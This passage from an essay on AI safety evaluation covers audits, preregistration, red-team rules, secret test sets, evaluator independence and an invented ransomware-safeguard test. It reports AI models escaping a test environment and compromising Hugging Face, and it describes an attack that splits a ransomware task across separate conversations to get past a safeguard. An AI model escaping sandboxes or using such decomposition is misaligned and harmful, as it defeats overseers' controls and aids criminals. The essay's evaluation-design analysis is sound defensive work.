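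Brundage and colleagues warn about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise", partly because official inspectors in finance have repeatedly criticised auditors for following procedures at the risk of missing larger problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining standard evidence with professional judgement, and setting up a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The body would help only if it used that power, and governments seem to have been reluctant to withdraw accreditation from Common Criteria laboratories.

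Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they would gain from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to want independent evidence that audits are worth what they cost, though not a reason to reject the proposal.

### A test plan fixed in advance

Preregistration means publishing a study's questions, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Medical researchers have long had to register clinical trials, and psychologists adopted preregistration after many published results failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI need it even more, because trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try hundreds and report only one.

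To demonstrate the problem, Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which differed in details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing among them.

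Vaccaro's template requires the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the treatment of refusals and the rule for interpreting the result. If another AI model scores the answers, the template also requires that model's version and instructions. The researcher must also disclose any pilot tests. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have chosen that prompt for producing the expected answer.

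*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect a model's measured safety, is an example of such disclosure. The researchers ran exploratory tests with 50 cases per condition, used the results to form hypotheses, and then registered a plan for the next phase. They acknowledge that basing the hypotheses on earlier tests makes the later results less impressive as predictions. They also ran a separate pilot to check their software and discarded its data before the analysis.

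Vaccaro, who writes about behavioural experiments, rightly thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room for this kind of choice because their test items are fixed. But the evaluator still chooses the judge, the settings and the number of answers per prompt, all of which can change a safety score considerably.

Registration doesn't stop a company from running the test privately first and registering a plan once it knows that the model will pass. Requiring the company to disclose pilot runs helps only if the company is honest. An outside evaluator with unpublished prompts is better protection.

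Registration doesn't make a benchmark better at detecting very rare harms either. Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for these harms and look for other evidence. A combined scheme should look for them mainly through adversarial search.

### A search with known limits

Readers can't interpret a failed search without knowing who searched, for how long and with what access. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators of AI models rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. Some also face "crushingly low" limits on how many requests they can send, and companies have updated models during an evaluation.

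Red-teaming reports should also include the exact instructions given to the red team, even when the red team is automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes simulations in which automated red teams worked from five instruction templates. Changing the instructions changed both the attacks they produced and the kinds of harm they found.

When testers evaluate an AI agent, the rules of engagement also have to limit what the model may access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The British test of Mythos 5 had a similar problem.

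The adversarial search also needs a positive control. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop about AI testing, suggests always including an unguarded version of the model when testing safeguards. This is a good control for the tasks, because if the unguarded model can't do them either, a refusal from the guarded one prevents nothing. But it doesn't show whether the testers are good at getting past safeguards, because an unguarded model has none. Checking that requires a model with a safeguard that someone already knows how to defeat, using a method the testers don't know.

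If the test plan dictates which attacks to try and how many times, red teaming becomes another benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming is often meant only to find examples of bad behaviour, not to measure anything. It is better to fix the conditions and leave the methods open, even though this makes results from different teams harder to compare.

### Deciding what a finding means

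Before the search begins, the evaluator should decide which results will block the release, which will require a repair and another test, and which will only be recorded. Otherwise the company and the testers will argue afterward about how much a result matters, as Sequoia did with California. Kelsey's intermediate attack goals for voting machines were an early attempt to prevent these disputes.

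The EU code similarly requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must take steps such as delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model, then add protections and assess the risk again. But the companies write the criteria themselves, much as a vendor writes its own security target, so a company with vague or lenient criteria will find it easier to pass.

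Evaluators can't list every possible finding of an adversarial search in advance, because the search is meant to find things nobody expected. A rule about consequences therefore works better than a rule about techniques. Unlike a list of forbidden jailbreaks, the rule "Any method that gives a novice a working recipe blocks the release" applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Any strict rule also gives the company a reason to want weak testers. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, with arbitration for disputes that remain. The auditors they propose would also let companies fix problems before publication. That seems sensible if the report still describes the original problem, because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell a search that found ten flaws, all later fixed, from one that found none.

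### Reusing findings as tests

When an evaluator saves an attack and reruns it on later versions, it becomes what software engineers call a regression test. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, combines red teaming with suites of these tests for AI features in fields like healthcare. Drawing on experience with an AI assistant for clinical research software, Zhou notes that a supplier's update to the underlying model can change a feature's behaviour even if nobody touches the product's code.

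Because developers can train on saved attacks, the evaluator needs to keep some variants secret. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without permission. They also suggest planting "canary" data, distinctive text that helps an auditor later detect whether a model has trained on the tests. A new NIST testing programme also withholds test data from models before testing, according to PYMNTS. The programme will initially focus on models that handle both images and text.

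Keeping test cases secret makes repairs harder, because engineers need examples of a flaw to fix it. A reasonable compromise is to give the company some of the examples and keep the rest secret to check the repair. Even the secret examples become less useful with repeated use, because they usually have to pass through the company's own servers, and the company can learn a little about their contents from each score.

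Some safeguards work by reading users' messages and looking for patterns of misuse. When testing one of these, the company can't promise to ignore the testers' messages without switching off the safeguard being tested. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that giving testers special treatment undermines a test of how a company polices its platform. In such cases the company has to let its monitors read the messages, and it can only make promises about what it does with them afterwards.

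### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, so they would test faster-changing things more often. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor the model's everyday behaviour for changes. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer held.

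The EU code already has a list of such triggers. A company must update its safety report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because:

- further training has changed the model's abilities or tendencies;
- the model has gained new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- somebody has been seriously harmed, or nearly harmed, by this model or a similar one;
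- better methods of evaluation have appeared.

If the company caused the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. In general, companies must also update the report on their most capable models every six months.

Deciding which changes are big enough is the difficult part, and Brundage and colleagues admit there is no consensus. If the threshold is too low, developers will have to choose between a patch and a certificate, as owners of certified routers do. The EU code partly avoids this problem by requiring an update only when a change weakens the case for safety, which an urgent repair to a safeguard normally wouldn't do.

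If the threshold is too high, dangerous changes will be missed. Under the code, a company can skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score at most slightly higher on quick benchmarks of ability, and the company must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. This is efficient, but it uses a fixed test to decide whether an adversarial search is needed. Retraining could weaken a safeguard without changing the ability scores, and the company might not know until somebody attacked the model. It would be useful to add a short adversarial search to the benchmarks.

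### Who chooses and pays the testers

The record of vendor-paid laboratories is a good reason not to let AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues add examples from other industries. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, the aircraft involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator felt "undue pressure" from managers. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing a lot of income if it upset its client.

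Making payment independent of the result helps, but an auditor may still want to be hired again. Auditors in other fields often have to limit the share of their income that comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. That would be difficult in AI because there are so few frontier companies. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each, which is over either limit.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, large business customers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy. They are particularly interested in insurers and regulators, but don't recommend one arrangement because there is little evidence about which works. They would require outside payment only at the two highest levels.

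Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate results, since they pay when something goes wrong. But a policy has a maximum payout, and an insurer has no financial reason to care how far a disaster exceeds it. A regulator's fund doesn't have this problem, though government agencies struggle to match private salaries.

Changing who controls access may matter more than changing who pays. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialised organisations that evaluate frontier AI, and those organisations mostly depend on the companies' goodwill for access to new models. Even an independently funded evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism of a company that can refuse it access next time. A combined scheme therefore needs a right of access as well as independent funding.

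### Protecting people who report flaws

Outsiders will also find flaws that the official testers miss, and they need to be able to report those flaws without being sued or losing their accounts. The EU code commits companies to giving independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. It also bars companies from retaliating against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing the results.

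The evaluators, for their part, mustn't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication more than 30 business days after the company learns of the flaw, except in rare cases such as when publication would make the danger materially worse.

This protection seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so someone who finds a flaw by accident while using an ordinary account may not have it. Brundage and colleagues call for "targeted safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith research that apply only if the researcher follows established practice. Some research needs such safe harbors because it can't be done within a company's terms of use. For example, a researcher may have to spread a harmful project across several accounts to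 test whether the company would notice.

Publishing flaws safely is harder for AI than for most software. A software company can usually release a patch and then let the finder explain the flaw. A jailbreak may keep working in slightly altered form after the developer has trained against it, and it may also work on other companies' models, as some attacks did in the prompt injection competitions. In that case, a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. A shared reporting channel would help, but it would need enough staff to check the reports, as curl's experience shows.

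### An invented example

Suppose a company's new chatbot is good at programming and has a safeguard meant to stop it from helping people write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The details and numbers in this example are made up.

A regulator picks the evaluator from an accredited list and pays it from a fund that all the large developers contribute to. The evaluator then registers its plan. It will send the chatbot 600 direct requests for help with ransomware, each written independently, and take one answer to each. The chatbot passes only if none of the answers is useful to a criminal. It must also answer at least 90% of 300 legitimate questions about computer security, so that it can't pass by refusing everything.

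The chatbot gives no harmful answers and deals properly with 285 of the legitimate questions. Six hundred results without a harmful answer put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate just below the registered threshold of 0.5%. A single harmful answer would have pushed the bound above the threshold, so a chatbot that failed once in a thousand requests would have only a 55% chance of passing, even though its true failure rate was well within the threshold. The evaluator could have reduced the risk of failing a good product by using more prompts and allowing a few failures.

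Two teams of four people then get 20 working days each to attack the chatbot. They may use several accounts, any language and conversations of any length, but they may not attack the company's staff or servers, and they must keep any code on an isolated machine. Their goal is to get useful help with ten ransomware tasks. The plan says what will happen if they succeed:

| Result of an attack | Consequence |
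|---|---|
| Useful help with five or more tasks | The chatbot fails, and the company must apply again |
| Useful help with one to four tasks | The company repairs the safeguard and the evaluator tests it again |
| A broken rule, but no useful help | The evaluator records it in the report |

One control is a version of the chatbot without safeguards. It completes nine of the ten tasks, so most of them are within the chatbot's abilities. The other control is an older version with a weakness that the evaluator knows about and the teams don't. Both teams find a way past its safeguards within a week.

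One team finds no successful attack on the new chatbot. On day 14, the other discovers that it can split a task into innocent-looking programming questions, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers. This works for three of the ten tasks, so the company has to repair the safeguard. The fixed test could not have revealed this flaw, because each of its prompts contained a whole task.

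If the second team had also failed, the result would have been encouraging but not conclusive. A team with a 22% chance of beating a safeguard like the older one would succeed in two out of two attempts about 5% of the time. Two successes against a single control are therefore weak evidence of the teams' skill.

The evaluator writes 60 variants of the attack, gives 40 to the company and keeps 20. The table shows how the repairs go.

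| | Before repair | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to the 600 direct requests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful attacks among the 40 shared variants | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful attacks among 20 secret variants | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Legitimate questions answered, out of 300 | 285 | 282 | 273 |

The first repair blocks every example the company has seen, but 6 of the 20 secret ones still work, because the company had mostly taught the chatbot to recognise particular wording. The second repair adds a monitor that compares a user's separate conversations. The evaluator writes 20 new secret variants, since the old ones have been through the company's servers, and the chatbot resists them all. The team that found the flaw spends another five days trying to exploit it again and fails.

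The chatbot passes, but the repair reduced the share of legitimate questions it answers from 95% to 91%, only just above the minimum. The 20 clean results are weak evidence that the flaw is gone, since the attack could still work up to 14% of the time. The company could reasonably release the chatbot on these results, but it would be wrong to announce that it had eliminated the flaw.

Two months later the company wants to let the chatbot run the code it writes. Adding a tool is on the list of events that reopen the evaluation, so the evaluator reruns all the fixed tests in a day and both teams get ten more days to search. The earlier result still describes the old version, but the company can't use it to advertise the new one.
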